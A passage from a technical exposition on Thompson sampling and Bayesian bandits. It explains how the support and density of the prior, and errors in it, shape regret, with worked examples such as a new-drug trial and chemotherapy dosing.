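| (0.7, 0.3) | +0.015 | +0.025 | Plays arm 1 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | +0.025 | −0.015 | Settles on either arm |
| (0.4, 0.3) | −0.015 | +0.025 | Keeps switching |

When both true means are above the midpoint, pulling either arm produces evidence that favours that arm. The prior and the luck of the early rewards determine which arm the learner settles on. If it settles on arm 2, it loses 0.1 per round from then on. Dai and colleagues call this regime self-confirming, and both possible outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria.

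When both true means are below the midpoint, playing either arm produces evidence that the other is better. Whenever the learner favours an arm, it plays that arm more often and so collects more evidence against it. Dai and colleagues proved that the posterior then never settles, and that its distribution approaches a fixed one. For the changes in the posterior to balance in the long run, the learner must play arm 1 in 62.5 per cent of rounds and arm 2 in the rest, so its average regret is 0.0375 per round.

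In both cases, the learner is right about the gap and wrong only about the level of the means. With means of 0.7 and 0.3, it is wrong about both, but it still finds the better arm because the midpoint lies between the true means.

Dai and colleagues apply their results to a firm that chooses between a high and a low price. The firm considers two demand curves with the same wrong slope. If it underestimates how strongly customers react to prices, sales at the high price can fall below the midpoint of the two curves' predictions, which favours the curve under which the low price is better. Sales at the low price can exceed the midpoint, which favours the curve under which the high price is better. The firm then switches between the two prices forever, although demand never changes. If it overestimates the reaction, it always settles on one price.

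### A grain of truth

These failures are impossible if the support contains the true vector and the learner explores enough. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual informal condition, a "grain of truth", which says that for very long runs it is enough for the prior to give the true instance some probability, however small. For finite priors, Gopalan and colleagues require that the true vector be on the prior's list with positive weight, and that each possible outcome have a probability between some Γ > 0 and 1 − Γ under every vector on the list. The prior in the new drug example meets this condition with Γ = 0.1 in both the good and the bad instance.

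A grain of truth in the prior does not guarantee that a Bayesian learner will find the best arm. The greedy learner in the new drug example has a correct prior and still plays arm 1 forever. A grain of truth is also not necessary, since the prior lacks one when the true mean is 0.8 and this does no lasting harm.

The condition is also little reassurance in short runs. Simchowitz and colleagues use the example of a news website that recommends articles to a new visitor. The site may have only a few chances before the visitor leaves, too few to correct a poor prior.

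With a continuous prior, the condition has to refer to neighbourhoods instead of single vectors. *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014) requires enough prior probability on parameters whose outcome distributions are close to the true one in KL divergence. This works because, after n plays of an arm, the data cannot reliably separate means that differ by less than about 1/√n. A density that is positive around the true mean gives a neighbourhood of that width a probability of order 1/√n. This lowers the neighbourhood's log-odds by only about (1/2)·ln n, while the evidence against any fixed wrong value grows in proportion to n.

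*Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* finds the same rate for smooth priors, with an exponent of 1/2 for each independent parameter. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) has a similar requirement, called "prior thickness", which allows the prior probability of a shrinking neighbourhood of the true parameter to fall exponentially, but no faster.

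Prior weight near the true reward vector helps only if similar vectors produce similar rewards. Liu and Li (2015) point out in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that without this continuity, Thompson sampling on an uncountable set of models has, in the worst case, regret proportional to T under most of them. This is because at most countably many models can have positive weight, and evidence for one model need not support the models near it.

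### Observations with probability zero

The weights can also become zero during a run. Suppose arm 2 is a new drug, and the prior's support for its mean contains only 1 (the drug always works) and 0 (it never works). A single failure gives the mean 1 a weight of zero, and no later success can restore it. If the drug always works and someone recorded the failure by mistake, the learner has permanently excluded the true mean.

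A success and a failure together have probability zero under both means. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined. Simchowitz and colleagues allow any distribution as the posterior in this case and suggest the prior as a default. Every later history also contains both outcomes, so under this default the learner uses its prior for the rest of the run.

Suppose this learner gives the mean 1 a weight of 0.1, arm 2's true mean is 0.6, and arm 1's known mean is still 0.5. With probability 0.4, the first play of arm 2 fails. The learner then plays arm 1 forever and loses 0.1 per round. Otherwise, it plays arm 2 until the first failure and then returns to its prior. After that, on average, it plays arm 2 in one round out of ten and loses 0.09 per round.

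This problem cannot arise if every reward vector in the prior's support gives every possible reward a positive probability or density. Bernoulli arms meet this condition when all means in the support lie strictly between 0 and 1, and Gaussian arms always meet it.

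## The prior's density: which reward vectors are likely

Two priors with the same support can describe very different problems. In the new drug example, the good instance could have weight 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner would consider the same two vectors possible in both cases. If the prior is correct, the learner's expected regret depends on how the prior spreads probability over the support. It depends on how uncertain the learner is about which arm is best, how likely the arms are to be nearly equal, and how wide a range the means cover. When there are many arms, it also depends on how many of them are likely to be close to the best.

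### Uncertainty about the best arm

Let q_a be the prior probability that arm a is the best one. The entropy of the best arm's identity is

H = −Σ q_a·ln q_a, summed over the arms.

It is zero if the learner is certain which arm is best and reaches its maximum, ln K, if all arms are equally likely to be best. Russo and Van Roy proved that with a correct prior and rewards between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling has

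BR(T) ≤ √(K·H·T/2).

In the new drug example, arm 2 is best with probability 0.1, so H is 0.325 and the entropy bound at T = 100 is 5.7. If both arms were equally likely to be best, H would be 0.693 and the bound 8.3. The bound √(2KT) is 20 in both cases. Even 5.7 is a weak bound here, because a learner that always plays arm 1 has a Bayesian regret of only 4. However, that learner's regret grows by 0.04 every round, so the entropy bound is lower from T = 204 onwards.

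H measures only uncertainty about which arm is best. A publisher may have no idea how many visitors will click on any headline but still be fairly sure which headline will get the most clicks. An earlier bound for a variant of Thompson sampling used the entropy of the whole prior over mean rewards, which is never smaller than H and can be much larger.

The table shows the bound for 10 arms and 10,000 rounds when arm 1 is the favourite and the other nine share the remaining probability equally.

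| Probability that arm 1 is best | H | Entropy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 339 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 299 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 165 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 62 |

For comparison, √(2KT) is 447 in every row. The entropy bound is smaller whenever H is below 4, which is always true with up to 54 arms. The entropy bound also improves during a run. If after 5,000 rounds the posterior gives one arm a 0.99 probability of being the best and splits the rest equally among the other arms, the bound for the remaining 5,000 rounds is 44, whereas √(2KT) gives 316.

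If the prior puts all its weight on one instance, H and the Bayesian regret are both zero. Liu and Li point out that this doesn't help if the true instance is a different one.

### The information ratio

The proof compares the regret in a round with what the learner finds out in it. Let I be the amount by which the learner expects the entropy of the best arm's identity to fall after the next reward. Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio as

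Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / I.

In round one of the new drug example, the entropy is 0.325. A success on arm 2 would raise it to 0.562, because the two cases would become closer to equally likely, and a failure would lower it to 0.080. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, these average 0.254, so playing arm 2 reduces the entropy by 0.071 on average. Thompson sampling plays arm 2 with probability 0.1, so I = 0.0071. The expected regret is 0.054, so Γ is 0.41.

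*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes Γ as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about the best arm, and H as the initial uncertainty. Suppose Γ never exceeds G. The information gains I add up to at most H on average, because entropy cannot fall below zero, so the squares of the per-round expected regrets add up to at most G·H. As in the proof of the √(2KT) bound, total regret is then at most √(G·H·T).

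It remains to show that Γ is at most K/2 for Thompson sampling. Let p_a be the posterior probability that arm a is best, and let d(a, b) be the change in arm a's expected reward if the learner found out that arm b was best. Because Thompson sampling plays each arm with probability p_a,

expected regret = Σ p_a·d(a, a), summed over the arms.

In the example, d(1, 1) is zero because arm 1's mean is known, and d(2, 2) is 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54. This gives 0.1·0.54 = 0.054, as before.

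The information gain I is an average of KL divergences. For each pair of arms a and b, with weight p_a·p_b, it compares the distribution of arm a's next reward if b is best with the learner's current prediction for arm a. By Pinsker's inequality, for rewards between 0 and 1 each divergence is at least 2·d(a, b)². Hence

I ≥ 2·Σ p_a·p_b·d(a, b)², summed over all pairs, ≥ 2·Σ p_a²·d(a, a)², summed over the arms.

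The square of a sum of K terms is at most K times the sum of their squares, so the squared expected regret is at most K·Σ p_a²·d(a, a)², which is at most K·I/2.

The last step for I drops the terms for pairs of different arms, which measure what rewards from one arm reveal about the others. When the problem has more structure, keeping these terms can give a lower limit on Γ. If the learner sees the rewards of all arms in every round, Γ is at most 1/2. In a linear bandit, each arm has a known list of d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights that all arms share. Russo and Van Roy proved that Γ is then at most d/2. For 1,000 arms with 5 features each, the limit is 2.5 instead of 500.

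In such problems, H can still be large because there are so many arms. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) points out that the learner doesn't need to find the exact best arm if many similar arms are almost as good. An approximate version of the truth is enough for low regret and takes far less information to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) obtains a regret bound of order d√(T log T) for linear bandits.

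*Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (Vashishtha and Maillard, 2025) extends the argument beyond rewards between 0 and 1 to rewards with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ², and gives a regret bound of σ√(2KT log K). The learner has a prior over entire reward distributions, so it does not have to assume a family such as the Bernoulli distributions.

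### Lower bounds and a factor of two

High entropy does not guarantee high regret. If the learner knows the two means but not which arm has which, the entropy H can be ln 2, yet regret stays bounded however long the run lasts. A lower bound in terms of H can therefore hold for only some of the priors with that entropy.

Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues proved the first such bounds in *On Bits and Bandits* (2024). For the hardest priors with entropy H, every learner has Bayesian regret of order at least √(KT·H/log K). Apart from constants, this is lower than Russo and Van Roy's upper bound by a factor of √(log K), which is about 1.5 for ten arms.

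Their argument uses Fano's inequality, which bounds how often anyone can guess correctly from limited information. Suppose 1,024 arms are equally likely to be best, so identifying the best one takes 10 bits. A learner that has gained 4 bits about it will name the wrong arm with probability at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. If every wrong arm is worse by at least ε, such errors put a lower limit on regret. Shufaro and colleagues use this to show that a learner that gathers at most R bits about the best arm has regret of order at least √(KT·log K/R) under some prior, so halving R raises this limit by about 41 per cent. With no information, regret is proportional to T.

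These bounds do not show how well Thompson sampling uses a particular prior compared with other learners that know it. For independent arms, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, where a mistake is any play of an inferior arm. This confirms a conjecture from 2014.

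The factor of two is easy to check for a single round. If the most likely best arm has probability p, playing it minimizes the error probability, at 1 − p. Thompson sampling is right with probability at least p², so its error probability is at most 1 − p² = (1 − p)(1 + p), which is less than 2(1 − p) unless p is 1. In the new drug example, the two error probabilities are 0.1 and 0.18. Sellke and Valiant combine a similar one-step estimate with dynamic programming for longer runs. The theorem does not directly limit regret, because it counts a mistake that loses 0.001 the same as one that loses 0.5.

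### A prior from a pharmacological model

A prior can also come from a scientific model, and its value then depends on how much the model reveals about the best arm. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) illustrates this with the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil, which some patients clear from the blood faster than others. The arms are eight dose levels, and each of the 12 rounds is one treatment cycle. The reward is 1 if the patient's exposure to the drug falls within a target range and 0 otherwise.

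If all eight doses are equally likely to be best, the entropy H is ln 8, or 2.08. A pharmacological model can turn a blood measurement into a recommended dose before the first round. According to the paper's calculation from published data on how much patients differ, such a recommendation can lower H by at most 0.77 on average, to 1.31. Russo and Van Roy's regret bound then falls from 10.0 to 7.9. The largest regret possible in 12 cycles is 12, so both bounds give little assurance for a single patient.

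The ratio of the two entropies, 2.08/1.31 = 1.59, is more useful. Since the bound depends on H·T, a learner without the model needs about 1.59 times as many cycles to reach the same average regret per cycle, ignoring constants and a factor of log K. In simulations, the learner without the model had 1.85 times as much regret as the learner with it, and standard dosing by body surface area had 1.79 times as much.

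Shufaro, Benor and Mannor stress that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. A model that overestimates the reward of every dose by the same amount still leads to the right choice, while a model with small errors can rank two neighbouring doses in the wrong order. They derive a limit on the decision-relevant error above which a model cannot reduce the entropy by a chosen amount, and a clinic can compute this limit before treating anyone. A model whose error is below the limit may still be useless, and a confident model that is wrong for the individual patient adds regret.

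### The probability of near-ties

Entropy doesn't measure how much reward a wrong choice loses. If two arms are equally likely to be best, H is ln 2 whether their means usually differ by 0.5 or by 0.005. A prior with a continuous density typically allows arbitrarily small gaps, and these determine how fast regret grows.

For two arms with gap Δ, a sensible learner loses at most about ΔT or log T/Δ, whichever is smaller. The two are equal at Δ₀ = √(log T/T). Let g be the prior density of the gap, and suppose it is positive and roughly constant near zero. Averaging over the gaps below Δ₀ gives

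g(0)·∫ ΔT dΔ = g(0)·(log T)/2,

and averaging over the larger ones gives

g(0)·∫ (log T/Δ) dΔ ≈ g(0)·log T·log(1/Δ₀) ≈ g(0)·(log T)²/2.

Bayesian regret therefore grows as (log T)², compared with log T on a fixed instance. Gaps between 0.01 and 0.1 are about ten times as likely as gaps between 0.001 and 0.01, but a learner with enough rounds incurs about ten times as much regret on the smaller ones. Each tenfold range of gaps thus adds about the same amount to Bayesian regret, a multiple of log T. As T grows, the learner can resolve smaller gaps, so the number of ranges that contribute also grows with log T.

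The extra logarithm disappears if near-ties are rare enough. For example, if g(Δ) is proportional to Δ near zero, the factor 1/Δ cancels and the average is of order log T. The average is also of order log T if the prior rules out gaps below some fixed size, as in the new drug example.

Tze Leung Lai proved in 1987 that the (log T)² rate is the best possible for such densities. For two independent arms with prior densities h₁ and h₂, the lower bound, as Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds*, present it, is proportional to

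(log T)² · 2∫ h₁(x)·h₂(x) dx.

The integral is the density of an exact tie, and it equals g(0)/2. With more arms, the constant adds up the densities of a tie between each arm and the best of the others. Lai also found a policy that attains the rate without using the prior, so in the long run knowing the prior hardly helps the learner, even though the prior determines how hard the problem is.

### Imaginary plays in a finite run

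Lai's results hold in the limit of large T. Atsidakou and colleagues derived bounds for any T, using a version of Bayes-UCB that adds a confidence margin to each arm's posterior mean. For Bernoulli arms with Beta(α, β) priors, they first fix the instance and show that, as long as the confidence intervals hold, the learner plays an arm with gap Δ at most

2·log T/Δ² − (α + β + 1)

times. They then average over the gap, much as above. The subtracted term is the number of imaginary plays in the prior, plus one. At T = 10,000 and a gap of 0.1, the limit is 1,842 plays before the subtraction. A Beta(3.6, 6.4) prior saves 11 of them and a Beta(36, 64) prior saves 101. The saving stays the same as T grows, so it eventually becomes negligible.

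For two arms with uniform priors, the resulting bound on Bayesian regret is about 4(log T)² plus smaller terms. The table compares it with the √(2KT) bound for Thompson sampling.

| T | Bound of order (log T)² | √(2KT) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 456 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 691 | 632 |
| 1,000,000 | 974 | 2,000 |

The bound with the better rate is smaller only after more than 100,000 rounds. Atsidakou and colleagues recommend taking the minimum of the two kinds of bound. They also give a bound of order log T, whose constant is an average of 1/Δ with the smallest gaps cut off at 1/T. If the density is positive at gap zero, this constant grows with log T, and the rate is (log T)² again.

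In their simulations with ten Gaussian arms and 1,000 rounds, one arm had a higher prior mean than the other nine. Regret fell as this difference increased, because near-ties with that arm became less likely. An earlier bound of order √T (ignoring logarithms) did not change, since it depended on the prior's variance but not its means. Bayes-UCB also had lower regret than UCB1, a similar algorithm that doesn't use a prior.

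### Why the √(KT) bound still stands

For large T, the √(KT)/20 lower bound for some priors is far larger than any constant multiple of (log T)². The two results are compatible for the same reason as the log T and √(KT) rates without a prior. The (log T)² rate holds for a fixed prior, while the hard prior behind the √(KT) bound changes with T.

With two arms and T = 10,000, a hard prior puts all its weight on gaps of the order of 0.01. The uniform density gives gaps below 0.01 a probability of only 2 per cent. At T = 1,000,000, the hard gaps are of the order of 0.001, and the uniform density gives gaps below 0.001 a probability of 0.2 per cent. Regret on these hard instances grows as √T while their probability shrinks as 1/√T, so they add about the same amount to the Bayesian regret at every T. A prior that was hard for 10,000 rounds becomes easy over a million, because the learner has plenty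 of time to detect its gaps.

So neither rate is right for all purposes. A publisher that tests headlines on a fixed number of visitors should ask how likely gaps near √(K/T) are under its prior. If most headlines differ by less than that, the problem is hard at this horizon, even though regret would eventually grow as (log T)².

### Wide priors

A wider prior has two opposite effects. It makes near-ties less likely, because it spreads the means further apart, but it also makes early mistakes more expensive. Consider two Gaussian arms whose prior means differ by 1 and whose prior standard deviation is s. The constant in Lai's bound is then

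exp(−1/(4s²)) / (√π·s).

Atsidakou and colleagues print a constant 2√2 times as large, which is valid as an upper bound.

| Prior standard deviation s | Tie density |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.06 |

When the prior means differ, the density of a tie is low for a narrow prior, because the favourite is nearly certain to be best, and it is also low for a very wide prior. Atsidakou and colleagues conclude that regret bounds need not rise or fall steadily with the width of the prior. If the prior means were equal, a narrow prior would make near-ties very likely. The constant would grow without limit as s shrank, but the regret over any fixed number of rounds would go to zero, since the arms would hardly differ.

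The cost of early mistakes has been harder to bound well. In the linear-Gaussian bandit, the unknown weights of the d features have a Gaussian prior, and the rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If each weight has prior standard deviation S and the arms' feature vectors have length at most 1, a 2020 bound by Kalkanli and Özgür is of order

d·√(T·(σ² + d·S²)),

apart from logarithms. The width S multiplies √T, as if the learner paid for a diffuse prior throughout the run. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, proved that Thompson sampling pays for it only once. Their bound is of order

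σ·d·√T + d·√d·S,

again apart from logarithms. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and takes d = 10, σ = 1 and T = 10,000.

| Prior standard deviation S | Width multiplies √T | Width adds a one-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,317 | 1,032 |
| 10 | 31,639 | 1,316 |
| 100 | 316,229 | 4,162 |

The theorem's constants and logarithms make each term of the new bound more than 20 times as large at these values, so the table shows only how the bounds depend on S.

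This regret does not recur, because data soon outweigh a wide prior. After n plays of a single Gaussian arm, the posterior variance is less than σ²/n, however wide the prior was. With σ = 1, one play brings the variance below 1 even if the prior standard deviation was 100. With d features, the learner needs about d informative plays to reduce the variance this way in every direction. A bad choice during these plays loses about √d·S, so the total regret from this phase is about d times that. Zhu and colleagues call this regret the burn-in.

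The proof by Zhu and colleagues follows the same division. Expected regret in a round can be high only if the chosen arm's posterior variance is large. They treat plays whose posterior variance exceeds 2σ² separately. These plays each remove so much uncertainty that their total regret depends on the initial width but not on T. The remaining plays produce the √T term, which depends only logarithmically on the width.

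If the arms include every direction, no policy can avoid the burn-in, and Bayesian regret is of order at least d·√d·S once T is at least d. In the lower bound, this term dominates while T is below about d·S²/σ², which is 1,000 rounds for S = 10 in the table. The result matters most when rewards have no natural limits. If all means lie between 0 and 1, a play can lose at most 1, so trying each of K arms once adds at most K to the regret under any prior. Zhu and colleagues assume that the prior is correct, and they list this as a limitation. The burn-in is therefore the regret from facing truly diverse instances, which is different from the regret from using a wide prior on instances that vary little.

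### Many arms near the top

Near-ties prolong learning when there are two arms, but with many arms they can make learning almost unnecessary, because a learner that misses the best arm is likely to find another nearly as good. With many arms, the important feature of the prior is therefore how much probability it puts close to the highest possible mean.

Suppose the arms' means are independent draws from the same distribution on [0, 1]. The distribution is β-regular if, for all small ε,

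c·ε^β ≤ Pr(mean ≥ 1 − ε) ≤ C·ε^β,

with positive constants c and C. A smaller β means more excellent arms. The uniform density has β = 1, so among 100 arms about ten have a mean above 0.9. The density Beta(2, 2) has β = 2, and only about three arms in 100 are that good.

Bayati and colleagues showed in 2020 that for β = 1, even greedy play has low regret in this setting. The learner plays each of the K arms once and from then on always plays the arm with the highest average so far. Its Bayesian regret is of order

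K + T/K,

apart from logarithms. The first term is the price of trying every arm. The second arises because, among K arms, some have a mean within about 1/K of the top, and settling on one of these loses at most about 1/K per round. With K near √T, both terms are of order √T. The √(KT) bound, which has to cover every prior, would give T^(3/4). For T = 10,000 and K = 100, that is 1,000, whereas K + T/K is 200.

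Greedy play fails with few arms because unlucky early rewards can make the learner abandon the best arm permanently. With many good arms, losing a few this way matters little because others remain. An inferior arm's observed average rarely stays high for long, so the learner switches to another arm, and thus explores even though it always picks the arm with the highest estimate. It stays with an arm only if the observed average remains high, which is likely only if the true mean is high too.

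Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, extended the result to a rule that chooses at random. After one play of each arm, annealed softmax picks an arm with probability proportional to

exp(η·average reward so far),

where η grows over time. With η = 100, an arm whose average is 0.01 below the highest is still about a third as likely to be chosen as the leader. If its average is 0.1 below, its chance is lower by a factor of about 22,000. The rule takes no account of how often the learner has played an arm, so an average from two plays counts as much as one from two thousand.

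Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every schedule that only raises η, or only lowers it, softmax performs poorly on some instance with few arms, and regret can grow in proportion to T. But Overman and Bayati proved that under a 1-regular prior, annealed softmax has Bayesian regret of order K + T/K, up to logarithmic factors, the same as greedy play.

The proof sets a threshold δ of about (log T)/K. Playing only arms within δ of the top loses at most δT in total. The prior makes about K·δ such arms likely, and each has a fair chance of keeping a high average throughout the run. The probability that all of them fail to do so therefore shrinks exponentially in K·δ, and is negligible for this choice of δ. While at least one of them keeps its high average, an arm whose average is lower by δ is picked in round t with probability at most about 1/t^c, where c > 1 is a constant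 in the schedule for η. The sum of these probabilities stays bounded however long the run lasts. When the rule departs from the leader, it therefore mostly picks another good arm.

The logarithms are not small at moderate horizons. For T = 10,000 and K = 100, δ is about 0.09, so δT alone is about 920. The theorem describes how regret grows but gives little indication of how large it is in such a run.

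Overman and Bayati chose this rule because it resembles a common way of training language models, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training makes those that pass an automatic check more likely. A model that already answers correctly reasonably often would correspond to a prior with many good arms. They present this as an analogy because the theorem does not cover such training.

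Greedy play and annealed softmax choose arms without using the prior, which only describes the population the arms come from. The learner can benefit from this prior without knowing what it is. Knowing more about individual arms can still help, mainly because the learner no longer has to try them all. In simulations, Overman and Bayati gave each arm its own Beta prior, scored the arms by their posterior means and skipped the initial round of plays. With many arms, these versions had lower regret than every other method they tested, including Thompson sampling, even when the arm-specific priors were noisy.

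## How much a wrong prior costs

A learner that gives the true instance too little weight can lose reward for a long time before it collects any evidence against its prior. In the new drug example, suppose the good instance is the true one, but the learner gives it a weight of 0.001. Thompson sampling then tries arm 2 with probability 0.001 per round, and playing arm 1 leaves that probability unchanged. The chance that it never tries arm 2 in 100 rounds is 0.999^100, or about 0.90. Each such run has a regret of 40, the largest possible, so the average regret is at least 36. Counting the rounds that the other runs lose before they first try arm 2 raises this lower bound to 38. With a weight of 0.1, fewer than 3 runs in 100,000 would never try arm 2.

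Very little data would correct this error. In the good instance, each play of arm 2 raises the log-odds of "good" by kl(0.9, 0.3) = 0.79 on average, so about nine plays take the odds from 1 to 999 to roughly even. A learner that watched someone else treat nine patients with the new drug would lose little from its prior. But Thompson sampling gets this data only when its own random draws select arm 2. Even if every play of arm 2 succeeds, it plays arm 1 for 999 rounds on average before the first play of arm 2, 333 more before the second, and about 1,500 in total.

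The opposite error loses much less reward here. Suppose the bad instance holds and the learner gives "good" a weight of 0.999, so the true instance again has a weight of 0.001. The learner now plays arm 2 in almost every round, and each play lowers the log-odds of "good" by 1.03 on average. After about seven plays, which lose 1.4 in total, the odds are roughly even. How long the error lasts therefore depends on whether playing the arm that the prior favours gives any information about which instance holds.

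### One true instance with prior weight p

Liu and Li worked out how Thompson sampling's regret in the true instance depends on the weight p that the prior gives it. They consider two arms and two candidate instances. The learner knows the reward distributions in both instances but not which instance holds. They proved that regret is of order at most

√(T/p) for every p, and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1.

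Dividing a small p by 100 can multiply regret by 10. The second rate shows how much a good prior can reduce regret when p is already close to 1.

The constants depend on s, the largest factor by which a single reward can change the odds. In the new drug example, s is 7, because a failure divides the odds by 7. The full bounds are 1,490·s·√(T/p) and 14,560·s⁴·√((1−p)T), and the second requires p ≥ 1 − 1/(8s²). These constants are far too large for practical use. Even with s close to 1, the first bound is below T only when T exceeds about 2.2 million divided by p. Liu and Li suspect that the dependence on s comes from their proof rather than from the problem.

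They also constructed instances showing that neither rate can be improved. For p ≤ 1/2 and T ≥ 1/p, some pair of instances gives a regret of at least √(T/p)/238. For T ≥ 1/(1−p), another pair gives at least √((1−p)T)/14. The table shows the rates and these lower bounds for T = 10,000.

| Prior weight of the truth | Gap in the hard instance | Rate | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.112 | √(T/p) = 3,162 | 13 |
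| 0.01 | 0.035 | √(T/p) = 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | √(T/p) = 316 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.035 | √((1−p)T) = 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.112 | √((1−p)T) = 3.2 | 0.2 |

The lower bounds have loose constants too. At p = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the hard instance has a gap of 0.354, and the theorem gives a regret of at least 4.2. But the learner has a 37 per cent chance of never trying the better arm in 1,000 rounds, which alone adds 130 to the expected regret.

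### The inverse of the truth's weight

The upper bounds rely on a property of Bayes' rule. If w is the posterior weight of the true instance, then 1/w is a martingale, meaning that in every round its expected value after the next reward equals its current value.

The new drug example shows it with small numbers. If the good instance holds and has a weight of 0.1, then 1/w is 10. A success on arm 2, which has probability 0.9, raises the weight to 1/4. A failure, which has probability 0.1, lowers it to 1/64. The expected value of 1/w is therefore

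0.9·4 + 0.1·64 = 10.

The general proof uses Bayes' rule, which gives the new value of 1/w after a reward r as Σ p(μ′)·L(r | μ′(a)), summed over all vectors μ′, divided by w times the true likelihood of r. Taking the expectation means multiplying by the true likelihood and summing over r, so the true likelihood cancels. This leaves 1/w times the sum of the probabilities that p assigns to all possible rewards, which is 1. The argument works for any number of arms and instances, and for any way of choosing arms.

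The learner still makes progress. The weight rises on average, in this case from 0.1 to 0.227. The average of its inverse stays level because the rare failures make the inverse very large.

The martingale property limits the chance that unlucky data will drive the weight on the truth very low. If the truth starts with weight p, the probability that its weight w ever falls to B or below is at most B/p. Otherwise 1/w would reach 1/B so often that its average would exceed 1/p. A learner that starts with a weight of 0.1 on the truth therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of that weight ever falling to 0.001.

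Liu and Li use this to follow the weight upwards in stages. The first stage starts with the weight at p and ends when it rises to 1.5p or falls to a much lower level B. While the weight is above B, the learner plays each arm with probability at least B, so evidence accumulates at a rate of at least about BΔ², where Δ is the gap. The stage therefore takes about 1/(BΔ²) rounds and loses about 1/(BΔ). The weight falls to B with probability at most B/p, and the learner then loses at most ΔT, which adds at most BΔT/p to the expected loss. Setting B = √(p/T)/Δ makes both terms equal to √(T/p), up to constants.

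The next stage starts at a weight of 1.5p, so its loss is √(2/3) times as large. The losses form a geometric series, so their sum is still of order √(T/p). The last stretch, from a weight of 1/3 upwards, needs a separate argument and adds regret of order √T.

The hard instance for small p resembles the new drug example. The better arm has mean 1/2 + Δ in the true instance and 1/2 − Δ in the false one, while the other arm has mean 1/2 in both. The learner gets information only from the better arm, which it plays with probability w, its current weight on the true instance. This weight therefore rises by an amount of order w²Δ² per round. When Δ = 1/√(8pT), the weight does not grow much beyond p for a substantial part of the run. In those rounds, the learner plays the wrong arm most of the time and loses Δ each time, for a total loss that is a multiple of √(T/p).

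When p is close to 1, the uninformative arm is better, and the learner has to rule out the false instance, in which the other arm is better. Only that other arm gives evidence about which instance is true, and the learner plays it rarely, with probability 1 − w, so it is slow to rule out the false instance. The average weight of the false instance stays above (1−p)/5 for the whole run, and the resulting loss is of order √((1−p)T).

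### What the two-instance result leaves out

The lower bounds also hold for any countable list of instances with two arms, because all the false instances can have the same reward distributions. The upper bounds are proved only for two arms and two instances. With more instances, the available bound is the Bayesian regret divided by p, which can give √T/p instead of √(T/p). For p = 0.01, this multiplies √T by 100 instead of 10. Liu and Li conjecture that the smaller factor is correct in general.

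Liu and Li's lower bounds also allow the false instances to be unrelated to the true one. The bounds therefore don't contradict the good results for uniform priors over a fine grid of mean reward vectors, where the true vector has a tiny prior weight but its neighbours are nearly right.

Non-Bayesian algorithms can also be sensitive to the prior. EXP4, an algorithm for adversarial bandits, can treat each candidate instance as an expert and use the prior as the experts' initial weights. If it is tuned to the prior's entropy, its regret bound depends on p in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm has a better worst-case dependence on p than Thompson sampling, at least with two arms and two instances.

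### The average loss from using P′ instead of P

A company that runs many tests will usually care more about its average loss than about any one instance. Simchowitz and colleagues let the instances come from P and compare two Thompson sampling learners, one with prior P and one with prior P′. If the means lie between 0 and 1, their expected total rewards differ by at most

2T²ε,

where ε is the total variation distance between P and P′. The bound holds for any two priors and any number of arms. It limits the difference in both directions, since a wrong prior can occasionally earn more than the correct one, for example by exploring less in a very short run.

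In the proof, both learners face the same instance, and their random draws are coordinated so that they choose the same arm as often as possible. Each choice depends on a single draw from the posterior, so while their histories agree, the probability that they choose different arms in the next round is at most the total variation distance between their posteriors. The remaining step is to bound this distance.

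After a particular history, the posteriors can differ much more than the priors do. In the new drug example, suppose the correct prior weight on "good" is 0.1 and the learner's is 0.001, so ε = 0.099. A success on arm 2 changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.003, which increases the distance to 0.247, while a failure reduces it to 0.015. A success has probability 0.36 under P, so the average distance is still 0.099.

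Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the average distance between the posteriors is at most 2ε in every round. To see why, we can draw an instance from P, run a learner on it, and record the instance together with the history. Drawing the instance from P′ instead would change the distribution of this record by exactly ε, because the same instance produces histories in the same way under both priors. We can also alter the P record by keeping its history and replacing its instance with a draw from the P′ posterior. The altered record differs from the P′ record only in the distribution of its history, so the distance between them is at most ε. By the triangle inequality, the altered record is within 2ε of the original P record. These two records have the same history and differ only in the posterior that supplies the instance, so the distance between them is the average distance between the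 posteriors.

The probability that the learners' choices first differ in a given round is at most 2ε. Summing over the T rounds, the probability that they differ at some point is at most 2Tε. Once they differ, one learner can collect at most T more reward than the other, so their expected total rewards differ by at most 2T²ε.

For some priors, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. If P and P′ are both Gaussian with independent arms and the same variances but different means, new data bring the posteriors closer together on every history, so the average distance never exceeds ε.

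### When the bound is informative

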